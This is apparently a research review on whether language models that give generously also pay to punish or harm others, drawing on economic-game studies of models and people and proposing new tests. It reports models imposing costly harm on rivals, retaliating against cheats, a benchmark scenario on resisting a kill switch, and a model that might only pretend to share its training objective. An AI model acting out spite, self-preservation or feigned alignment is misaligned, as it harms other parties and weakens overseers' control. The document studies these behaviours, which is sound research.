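In the second-party punishment game, the model and its partner each start with 100 points. The model gives the partner 50, which the rules double to 100, and the partner gives nothing. This leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then spend points to remove 30 of the partner's. In the third-party game, the model sees one player gain 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50. It can then spend points to remove 30 from the taker.

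The table leaves out the public goods game, where most results resembled those in the prisoner's dilemma. Gifts and lowest acceptable offers are average amounts out of 100.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Cooperates | Lowest offer accepted | Fines as victim | Fines as third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95% | 10 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16% | 7 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96% | 9 | 100% | 100% |
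| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3% | 8 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3% | 10 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0% | 22 | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100% | 20 | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 32 | 96% | 22 | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 | 100% | 28 | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 10 | 0% | 21 | 57% | 59% |

GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time, but when a partner cheated it, it fined the partner only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 3% of the time and fined partners who had cheated it 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always did both, and o1 did neither very often, at least when it was the victim.

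The next table gives the correlations between giving and punishing across the ten models, calculated from these results.

| | Lowest offer accepted | Fines as victim | Fines as third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift as dictator | −0.29 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Public goods game | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

This looks like the human pattern, in which giving is nearly unrelated to retaliation but correlates positively with third-party punishment in some samples. The evidence is weak, however. With ten models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. The two versions in each pair are also closely related, so there are fewer than ten independent cases. The third-party correlations depend heavily on o1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, the only two models that punished less than 80% of the time.

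The order of the options is another problem. "Option A" was always to punish in both fining games, and always to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. A model that tended to pick the first option would therefore seem both cooperative and punitive. However, the dictator game has no lettered options, and gifts in it still correlate at 0.53 with third-party fines.

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces both cooperation and punishment. The claim about cooperation is well supported, because the reasoning version gave or cooperated less in all 15 comparisons. The claim about punishment is only partly right. Reasoning versions fined less as victims in all five pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Claude demanded higher offers and fined more often as third parties than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 gave less than DeepSeek-V3 (28 points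 against 49) but demanded a higher offer (22 against 10), so giving fell while one kind of punishment rose.

Li and Shirado deliberately didn't tell the models whether they would meet the same players again, so a fine could have been an attempt to get better treatment next time. The experiment therefore can't separate deterrence from a wish to retaliate.

### Envy and guilt weights

These results also imply envy and guilt parameters. If a responder's lowest acceptable offer is $m$ out of 100, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives

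$$\alpha = \frac{m}{100 - 2m}$$

GPT-4o's average of 10 implies an envy parameter of about 0.13. It split the money equally in 99% of dictator games, which implies a guilt parameter above 0.5. So GPT-4o acts as if it minds being ahead much more than being behind, which Fehr and Schmidt assumed nobody would. The single pair of parameters that best fitted Blanco and colleagues' British participants was 0.91 for envy and 0.38 for guilt.

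The other models' implied envy parameters range from 0.08 for o1 to 0.61 for the direct version of Qwen3-30B, all below the human figure. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a parameter of only 0.11, fined the cheat in every game. In models, as in people, accepting a poor offer and letting a cheat go unpunished appear to be separate dispositions.

### Bystanders who punish almost any inequality

In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models punished as third parties in encounters that the instructions described as one-off. One player divided 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. The third party had 10 points and could pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to wipe out everything the divider had kept. Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 1,017 copies of each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), giving each copy the age, sex and personality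 scores of one of the people.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the fee rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and the fee generally affected them less. GPT-3.5 punished more when the fee was higher. The fact that people played for real money explains little of this contrast, because the stakes were only about a tenth of a yuan per round.

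A wish for equality can't explain fines for a 16–14 split. If the observer pays 5 points, the three players' totals go from 16, 14 and 10 to 0, 14 and 5, which more than doubles the gap between the highest and lowest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models follow a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment. This explanation is consistent with the fines, and it would mean that a model can punish severely without envy or a grievance of its own.

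Liu and colleagues also found that models punished more when first asked to rate their emotions, and concluded that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative rating tends to continue in a way that fits it. Either way, asking about feelings changes the behaviour the experimenter is trying to measure.

The experiment didn't measure how much the models gave, though the personality scores included how generous each person had been when dividing money. If a model punishes more when told to act as a generous person, that shows what it associates with generous people, and it may behave differently without a persona.

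### Punishment that doesn't raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had copies of the same model play Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game. The study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives each model's average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens, and how many more punishment points a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means that players who contributed more were punished more.

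| Size | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra points per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Teo's benchmark for people is an increase in contributions of about 12 tokens. The models' contributions fell slightly at every model size, and at three of the six sizes the models mostly fined high contributors. Teo also found almost no correlation between the points a player received in one round and the points it assigned in the next (−0.13 to 0.12), and concludes that the models don't retaliate.

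The instructions may explain much of this. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions and doesn't mention earlier fines. An agent given only this prompt would have had nothing to retaliate against. The printed prompts for choosing a contribution don't mention fines either, so the agents may have had no indication that free riding was risky.

Wording and parsing add further doubt. The contributions in the table come from a version that called the fines "deductions". When Teo called them "fees", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 in the last round, slightly more than without punishment. The targeting of fines also changed with the wording. The program recorded zero points when it couldn't read an agent's answer. Teo thinks this hardly affects the correlations, but enough false zeros would hide a real tendency to retaliate.

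Small models may have fined high contributors by mistake rather than out of hostility, treating "assigning points" as a reward even though the instructions said that each point removed three tokens. The model sizes that contributed most without punishment also assigned the most extra points to high contributors (a correlation of 0.88, though across only six sizes), which would fit cooperative models trying to reward cooperation.

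### Paying to stay ahead

None of the experiments so far let a model harm a player who had done nothing wrong in a game designed to detect spite. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Each of its eight models chose among four options that gave points to itself and a rival model. It could then change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the rival had supposedly chosen. These are the payoffs in one version, partly worked out from the reported scores.

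| Option | Own points | Rival's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

A model that maximized only its own points would choose A, which is also the best option for the rival. Choosing B means giving up 1 point to take 5 from the rival. The game can therefore detect whether a model gives up points to harm the rival, but not whether it would give up points to help.

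After an aggressive move by its rival, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the rival's score, which could be spite or retaliation. Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose larger ones on its rival, especially in a version where the more harmful options also widened the gap between them.

Costly harm was more common than Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels suggest. They cite GPT-5 Mini's choice of B as an example of reasoning without envy, though the model explained that A would leave it behind. They also describe Mistral Small as cooperative because it chose B and appealed to fairness, but note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gained a relative advantage by choosing B. They seem to have based the labels more on the models' explanations than on the payoffs.

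Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player prefers B to A only if its envy parameter exceeds its guilt parameter by more than 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose B in every round of this version, but its lowest acceptable offers in Li and Shirado's experiment imply an envy parameter of about 0.34, which is too low for it to choose B. DeepSeek-V3's is even lower, at about 0.13. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the instructions described an evaluation out of 100 points and included repeated updates on who was ahead. A model may look generous in a dictator game and competitive in a contest, so one pair of envy and guilt parameters can't describe its behavior in both.

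### A test that measures all three

These five studies leave a gap. Li and Shirado measured giving and costly punishment in the same models, but not unprovoked harm. The models they tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, well before Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ramamoorthy and colleagues measured costly harm but did not measure giving.

A better test would give every model the same few choices, with the same fee throughout. The table lists the model's points first and the partner's second. The last row adds a third number, the points of a theft victim.

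| What is measured | What has happened | Before | The model can pay 5 to | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | Nothing | 50, 50 | Add 15 to the partner | 45, 65 |
| Unprovoked harm | Nothing | 50, 50 | Remove 15 | 45, 35 |
| Harm when behind | A computer set unequal amounts | 40, 60 | Remove 15 | 35, 45 |
| Retaliation | The partner took 10 from the model | 40, 60 | Remove 15 | 35, 45 |
| Retaliation at 1:1 | The partner took 10 from the model | 40, 60 | Remove 5 | 35, 55 |
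| Third-party punishment | The partner took 10 from someone else | 50, 60, 40 | Remove 15 | 45, 45, 40 |

The third and fourth choices have identical payoffs, so the difference in how often a model fines its partner measures its response to the theft itself, separate from any envy of the partner's gains. If a model fines a thief 60% of the time and a partner who was merely lucky 25% of the time, its retaliation score is 35 percentage points.

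The instructions should say that the players will never meet again and that the partner won't learn of the fine. But a model might ignore this and punish out of a habit suited to repeated games. The largest Qwen 2.5 model usually contributed as much as before even when Teo told it that a round was the last one. So the experimenter should also run a version with nine more rounds and check whether the model's cooperation changes. Gemini 3 Pro clearly responds to the end of a game. If a model like that still pays to punish in a single encounter, deterrence is unlikely to be the reason.

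To address the problems above, the experimenter should shuffle the order of the options, treat unreadable answers as missing, ask about emotions only after the choice, and check that the model can work out each player's final points. Some versions should describe the game as a contest and others should not. In some, the points should stand for a user's money, because that is closer to what a working agent would risk.

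Repeating one prompt 100 times isn't enough to make the measures reliable. It shows precisely how a model responds to that wording, which could be quite different from how it responds to another. If models' scores on two wordings of the same choice have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ wordings is

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If different wordings correlate with each other at an average of $r = 0.3$, one wording has a reliability of 0.3 and ten combined have a reliability of 0.81. Low reliability can hide a real link between giving and retaliation in models, as it can in people.

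### Three separate correlations

The experimenter can then correlate giving with retaliation in three ways. The most obvious is across models, to see whether the more generous ones retaliate more. The main difficulty is getting enough models. With 25, as in Affonso's comparison, a correlation has to be about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and reliably detecting one of 0.25 would take about 120 unrelated models. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so the experimenter should compare models within developers as well as between them.

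Personas provide many more cases, because an experimenter can tell one model to act as hundreds of people and test whether the personas that give more also retaliate more. As with Liu and colleagues' personas, this measures the associations between human traits that the model has learned. The test might find a strong link because the training text describes generous people as forgiving, even if human behaviour shows no such link.

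The third correlation is across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. The experimenter should correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, because the levels of two unrelated tendencies that both happen to rise over a long stretch of training will have a correlation close to 1.

The experimenter should keep the three correlations separate. The more generous models could retaliate more even if the more generous personas within each model retaliate less, just as a correlation across villages can differ from the correlation among the people within them.

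The views of human giving and punishing make different predictions about these correlations. For the strict version of the spite view, retaliation means the plain rate of fining thieves, because that version assumes a fixed weight on others' payoffs, which rules out a response to the theft itself.

| View | Giving and retaliation | Giving and unprovoked harm | Thief against lucky partner |
|---|---|---|---|
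| One trait | Positive | No clear prediction | Fines the thief more |
| Separate dispositions | Near zero | Near zero | Fines the thief more |
| One scale, strict version | Negative | Negative | Fines both equally |
| One scale for unprovoked acts only | Near zero | Negative | Fines the thief more |

A view could be right about one of the three correlations and wrong about another. For example, giving and retaliation might be unrelated across models because developers train their models differently, but still rise together across the checkpoints of a single model.

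Whether a generous agent can retaliate at all is an easier question, because one clear case would answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly such a case. It gave away an average of 41 points out of 100 and cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma, yet 92% of the time it paid to fine a partner who had cheated it. We still lack evidence that it would do so when told the encounter was the last, and that it would not fine a partner who was merely lucky.

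## Whether training for helpfulness reaches retaliation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shares generously and usually fines a partner who cheats it, though its developer probably didn't intend to teach it to fine anyone. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of human writing (pretraining). They then train it on conversations and reward answers that people rate as helpful, honest and harmless. In most of these conversations, a user asks for something and the model provides it. Users may be rude, but they rarely take anything from the model, and it has no way to fine them.

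On a narrow view, training a model to be helpful teaches it generosity but hardly affects retaliation, which depends on what the model absorbed from human writing and on chance. On a broad view, the training shapes the model's general character, so a model that learns to be kind to users also learns restraint towards people who wrong it. If the broad view is right, more helpfulness training should make a model retaliate less.

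### Four routes to spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe four ways training could produce spite. The Center is a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. They define spite broadly, as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake in at least some conditions, so their definition includes a wish for revenge.

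One way training could produce retaliation is by rewarding good bargains. If proposers in an ultimatum game know that a responder rejects anything below 40 out of 100, they will offer her 40. Training could therefore favour an agent that really wants to hurt people who make low offers, because that desire commits it to rejecting them. The desire helps only if others can tell that the agent has it. Otherwise the agent gets the same low offers and loses money by rejecting them.

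Competition could also teach an agent to harm others. Suppose two agents have 10 and 11 points, and a developer keeps the one with the higher score. If the agent with 10 gives up 1 point to remove 3 from its rival, it wins 9 to 8. After enough rounds of this, the agent may come to value harming rivals as an end in itself.

A model can also pick up spite by imitating people who retaliate when they gain nothing. Macé and colleagues note that people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers, but few have a general wish to impose large harms on others. A model that learned from people should therefore retaliate much more readily than it harms strangers.

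The last route is faulty generalisation. Agents may learn to cooperate because a single defection would end cooperation for good. If nobody defects during training, nobody carries out the threat, so training never corrects its harshness. An agent that later meets someone who defects by mistake may punish them forever.

Commitment and competition require agents that bargain or compete with each other, so they matter little for a model trained only on helpful conversations. Imitation and faulty generalisation could affect any chatbot. This fits the narrow view, but Macé and colleagues describe possibilities without measuring how often they occur.

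The proposed changes follow from the four routes. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, compare agents by their absolute scores, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove spiteful examples from human data. They could also search for situations that provoke a model into conflict and penalise spiteful responses, which would give the model experience that ordinary conversations don't provide.

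Macé and colleagues concede that other agents may offer worse deals to a model they think is forgiving, though the effect should be small if those agents can't easily tell how spiteful the model is. They also say that the changes might make a model less competitive, and that developers need a way to distinguish spite from punishment they want to keep.

The biggest doubt concerns models whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite would matter most in these models. If a model's early habits become lasting goals, developers have to predict both the habits and the goals. If the training objective matters more than the order of events in training, a less competitive objective might help, unless the model only pretends to share it. Macé and colleagues still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

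### A general factor without provocation

The best support for the broad view is evidence that models which behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty, privacy protection and accepting correction. Users in these scenarios often keep pressing the model. In one, a user wants help pitching a business that loses $90 on every customer, and when the model objects, he cites his experience with start-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores.

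About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. One factor accounted for 60% of the variation and the next for 8%. Petrova and Burden call the larger one a general alignment factor, where alignment roughly means behaving as people would want.

None of the 37 behaviours is retaliation, and none of their definitions involves someone cheating the model or the model having a chance to retaliate. The closest is "multi-agent coordination", defined only as appropriate behaviour in settings with several agents. It loads 0.86 on the general factor, but agents can coordinate without anyone being wronged. A pushy user could count as a provocation, but the test measures only whether the model gives in. The scenarios are public, so someone could check whether anyone is actually wronged in them.

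The general factor accounts for only about 1% of the differences between models in self-preservation, which, like retaliation, sets the model's interests against someone else's. Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.11. One scenario asks the model whether it would want its operators to remove a kill switch. Petrova and Burden conclude that better-aligned models preserve themselves less, but their scoring gives a 5 to a model that supports the kill switch, so a negative loading would suggest the opposite. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the sign could easily be chance. The general factor might also explain little of retaliation, especially since Li and Shirado's results show almost no correlation between a model's gifts and the fines it imposes as a victim.

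A correlation across models also doesn't show that training one behaviour changes another. Suppose some developers train their models to be honest and, separately, to protect privacy, while others do neither. Honesty and privacy will be correlated across models even if training one has no effect on the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. They also found that more capable models scored higher (a correlation of 0.72), so part of the factor may be general ability.

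### Training on one game

Training a model and measuring what changes is more informative. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users, and it also began to give malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. This largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason. The model seems to have learned something about how to treat people, as the broad view would predict. But the people it gave bad advice to had done nothing to it, so this is evidence about unprovoked harm, not retaliation.

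Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, come closer to measuring giving and retaliation before and after the same training. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own points. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own points and to the points it would get if everyone acted as it did.

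Lu and colleagues then tested all three versions on the same kind of prisoner's dilemma, and on trust and ultimatum games not used in training. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer 50–50 or an unequal split, and a rejection left both players with 10 points. The table shows how often each version rejected the unequal split.

| Split (proposer, responder) | Fee | Fine | Original GPT-4o | "Rational" | "Moral" |
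|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 30 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 65, 35 | 25 | 55 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 70, 30 | 20 | 60 | 0% | 4% | 34% |
| 75, 25 | 15 | 65 | 0% | 76% | 40% |
| 80, 20 | 10 | 70 | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| 85, 15 | 5 | 75 | 46% | 100% | 98% |
| Average | | | 8% | 44% | 51% |

Training made both versions much more willing to pay to hurt an unfair proposer by rejecting the offer, and the increase was similar in both. It reduced positive reciprocity slightly in the moral version and sharply in the rational version. The moral version returned money in the trust game 88% of the time, compared with 95% before training, and returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma 89% of the time, compared with 98%. The rational version returned money 55% of the time and never returned cooperation.

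Both trained versions always proposed an equal split, up from 96%. This may not be generosity, because they also predicted that other players would reject unequal splits more often.

Lu and colleagues weren't trying to teach models to reject offers. A player who cares only about her own points accepts, because 15 is more than 10, and they say a player who follows the moral rule also accepts any offer. The rejections therefore look like the accidental generalisation that the narrow view expects. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were also selfish and hardly ever cooperated, but they accepted unequal offers.

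The rejections may not all be retaliation. In the rational version's training examples, the second player's best move was always to defect, and the model may have carried this over to the responder's role. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rational version still accepted every offer of 35 or 40. Letting a random device make the offers, as in Blount's experiment with people, would show how much of the rejection is retaliation. With only one version of each kind, it is unclear whether repeating the training would give the same result.

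The change would not have shown up in a summary of the model's preferences. When Lu and colleagues fitted envy and guilt weights to all the games together, the envy weight fell from 0.04 to slightly below zero in both trained versions. Yet under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who rejects 25 points when the proposer would get 75 must have an envy weight above 0.5. Standard safety tests would not have shown the change either. Fine-tuning made the model less biased and harder to trick into giving harmful answers, so improvement on such tests doesn't guarantee more restraint.

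### Changing the model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training it, through *steering*. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and researchers alter these numbers while the model writes. If altruism and restraint have a common source inside the model, steering it towards one should affect the other.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, instructed Qwen 2.5-7B to answer moral dilemmas either altruistically or selfishly. They took the average difference $x$ between the activations in the two cases. When the model later played games, they changed its activations $a$ to

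$$a' = a + kx$$

where $k$ is the strength of the steering. At $k = 3$, the model's average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering towards selfishness had a weaker effect, and beyond $k = -2$ the model gave more again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite directions inside the model. Strong steering also makes its answers less coherent, which could explain some of the odd results.

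Steering the model towards forgiveness with the same method made it punish more in one game, even though a second model rated its explanations as more forgiving. In that game, the model and another player each got $25 from a shared pool, and the other player then took an extra $15. The model could pay $5 to remove $15 from him. In trust games with a partner who had cheated before, the steered model sent less money, often about $30, and described this as a cautious way to rebuild confidence.

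A developer who rewarded forgiving language could produce the same mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. Sun and Zhang tested only one small model, so the pattern may not hold for other models. They also didn't try the altruism steering in the punishment game, so we don't know whether making the model more generous would also make it punish less.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of 49% of the money when told it was a generous decision-maker and 22% when told it was a selfish one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, to find features that differed between the two cases. When they replaced the values of these features with those from the other case, the model's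 gifts shifted in the expected direction, so the features help cause the giving.

Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from these features and used it in other games without telling the model to be generous or selfish. Steering towards generosity raised the share of its money the model sent in the trust game from 16% to 43%, while steering towards selfishness lowered it to 3%. Steering towards generosity also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game, so it became more willing to give up money to reject unfair offers, as strong reciprocity would predict.

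Another possible explanation is that the steering pushes any answer about dividing $100 towards 50. To check whether it simply changes numbers, Zhang and colleagues gave the model three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers barely changed. But the puzzles have correct answers and don't involve dividing anything. A better check would make each dollar offered worth four dollars to the responder. An offer of $20 would then leave both players with $80, so a concern for equality should move the lowest acceptable offer towards $20, while a pull towards the midpoint should move it towards $50.

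### Lessons that make cooperation worse

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried to teach cooperation through experience. Groups of four models played two prisoner's dilemma games and a short public goods game, then a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, and the researchers added them to the next prompts. This changed just the models' instructions, so it is only a rough guide to what training would do.

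| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three earlier games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three earlier games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| Planned order with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full course reduced payoffs by 27%, and the content of the lessons caused the drop. When the researchers replaced the strategic lessons with bland advice, such as considering one's options carefully, payoffs were higher than with no preparation. In the full course, 62% of the models' written explanations showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call learned pessimism, compared with under 5% after neutral lessons. One agent decided to defect from the first round because earlier games had ended in mutual defection. Another agent, which had played only the short public goods game beforehand, cited its lessons as a reason to fine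 the lowest contributor, whose 10 tokens were close to the others' 12 to 15.

Lower payoffs can result from lower contributions, more punishment or both, so the fall in payoffs doesn't measure retaliation. A separate experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence about punishment. When the models could send each other one-word messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. Contributions increase a group's total earnings, so the fall must have come from the fees and fines. The messages made the models more cooperative but also led to more costly punishment, though the models may have imposed some of the fines to enforce cooperation rather than to retaliate.

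### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured both a model's dictator gifts and the fines it pays to impose, before and after the same training. Lu and colleagues' experiment came close, but it used ultimatum offers and rejections instead. A direct test would also need to vary whether the training included provocation, because the narrow and broad views differ on whether a model needs that experience to learn restraint.

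Researchers could start with a model trained to follow instructions only on neutral tasks, such as summarising documents. They could train some copies on ordinary helpful conversations, and others on the same conversations plus examples in which someone cheats the assistant and it doesn't retaliate. Each kind of training would need several copies, so that chance variation in one copy didn't decide the result. The table shows how retaliation should change from the starting model.

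| Training | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversations | Little consistent change | Falls |
| Helpful conversations plus provocation | Falls | Falls by a similar amount |

The researchers could measure retaliation with the thief and the lucky partner from the test proposed earlier. They should also check that the examples of restraint haven't just taught the model never to press the button marked "punish".

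Retaliation could also rise after training on helpful conversations alone. Costly rejection rose when Lu and colleagues taught GPT-4o a moral rule and when Zhang and colleagues steered Llama towards generosity. If helpful conversations teach a model to give more weight to fairness, they may make it more generous and also more likely to punish cheats.

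## Whether readiness to punish should count as cooperative

If training can change how readily a model punishes, developers have to decide whether it should punish more or less readily, and evaluators have to decide how to score punishment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can help cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another. An evaluator could add the fines an agent imposes to its cooperation score, subtract them, or report them separately.

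### Adding fines to the score

The main reasons to count punishment as cooperative are that groups contribute more when free riders expect fines, and that other players can exploit an agent that never retaliates. Li and Shirado take this view. They describe fines as norm enforcement and treat reasoning models' lower rates of punishment and cooperation as losses.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the models played each game once, all but the oldest defected almost every time. When the same players met repeatedly and could respond to each other's past moves, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The paper calls players who always cooperate second-order free riders, because they leave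 the punishing to others.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes two ratings that differ on whether readiness to punish counts as cooperative. The "Eigenjesus" rating rewards a player for cooperating, especially with cooperative players. The "Eigenmoses" rating also rewards defecting against defectors, so a player who always cooperates does well on Eigenjesus but worse on Eigenmoses.

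However, the players in these games retaliate by defecting, which isn't costly punishment. The results are a good reason to credit an agent for refusing to keep cooperating with a cheat, but a weaker reason to credit it for accepting a loss to hurt the cheat.

### Subtracting fines from the score

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues compared the two ways of responding to a cheat. They had 104 students in Boston play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance after each round that the pair would play another. In some sessions, instead of cooperating or defecting, students could punish by giving up 1 point to take 4 from their partner.

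The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices when cooperating gave the partner 2 points, and from 43% to 60% when it gave the partner 3. But average earnings didn't change significantly. Students who punished more earned less, and in one version of the game none of the five highest earners ever punished.

The most successful students answered defection with defection. Defecting gained a student 1 point and took 1 from the partner. Punishing instead left the student 2 points worse off than defecting would have, and the partner 3 points worse off. Bad luck with partners probably doesn't explain the punishers' low earnings, since students who were more likely to punish right after a defection also earned less.

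*When Punishment Pays* objects that the students had to punish instead of cooperating, whereas most experiments let people do both. It also argues that pairs don't need fines, because a player can hurt a defector just by defecting, while in a larger group that would hurt the cooperators too. This second objection limits the result to pairs, but many agents will negotiate with one other party at a time. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also studied pairs, in which one player could punish more severely than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. If the partner also punished them, it didn't help, and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

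Fines can fail in groups too, if the target can retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage to the public goods game in which players who had lost points could pay to fine whoever had fined them. Players retaliated after about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish.

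*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports that contributions in the last round averaged about 3 out of 20 when players could retaliate against punishment. In control sessions where they couldn't, the average was 9 among strangers and 12.5 among players who stayed together, though each of these sessions had only 12 people. Among players who stayed together, 30% contributed more after being fined, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One man assigned 77 punishment points without making his group more cooperative, and by the end he was contributing less himself.

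Counter-punishment doesn't always have this effect. Andrighetto et al., in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, found that groups contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not targets could retaliate. Agents that can talk to each other may therefore avoid some of the damage from counter-punishment.

Punishment can raise contributions without benefiting the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, contributing made the group poorer. In one version, players still contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish each other, compared with 0.7 when they couldn't. An evaluator who counted contributions as cooperation would have given the punishers credit for behavior that harmed the group.

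### Punishers who profit

Punishment can also reduce cooperation when people distrust the punisher's motives. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports experiments in which a dictator either kept $20 or split it equally with a recipient, and a third party could then take money from the dictator. Some third parties received a bonus for doing so. Dictators shared about 58% of the time with no punisher and 59% with an unpaid one, but 49% with a paid one.

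In a version with several rounds, Alam and Rai recorded how often the third parties punished.

| What the dictator did | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Split equally | 8% | 23% |

Sharing reduced a dictator's risk of punishment by 49 percentage points when the punisher was paid and by 43 when the punisher was unpaid. A dictator who cared only about money therefore had slightly more reason to share when the punisher was paid, yet dictators shared less. The drop appeared in the first round with paid punishers, before dictators had any experience of them. It disappeared in another experiment that allowed punishers to take money only from dictators who had kept everything.

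These punishers gained from punishing, so this was not costly punishment. But the result suggests that even occasional fines on cooperators, or just the fear of them, can undo the benefits of fining defectors. Intuition also seems to be a poor guide to scoring, since 42.5% of recipients chose a paid punisher when they could choose their conditions, which lowered their expected earnings from $5.84 to $4.87.

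### Two agents with the same score

Adding the number of fines to a cooperation score, or subtracting it, ignores who was fined and why. Suppose two agents each share 70 times out of 100, then have 100 further encounters in which they can fine a partner. Agent A fines only defectors, and only while a fine could still change someone's behaviour. Agent B fines anyone who is ahead of it.

| Partner's behaviour | Partner's position | Can a fine deter? | Encounters | Fines by A | Fines by B |
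|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | Ahead | Yes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defected | Not ahead | Yes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Defected | Ahead | No | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperated | Ahead | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperated | Not ahead | Yes | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100 | 40 | 40 |

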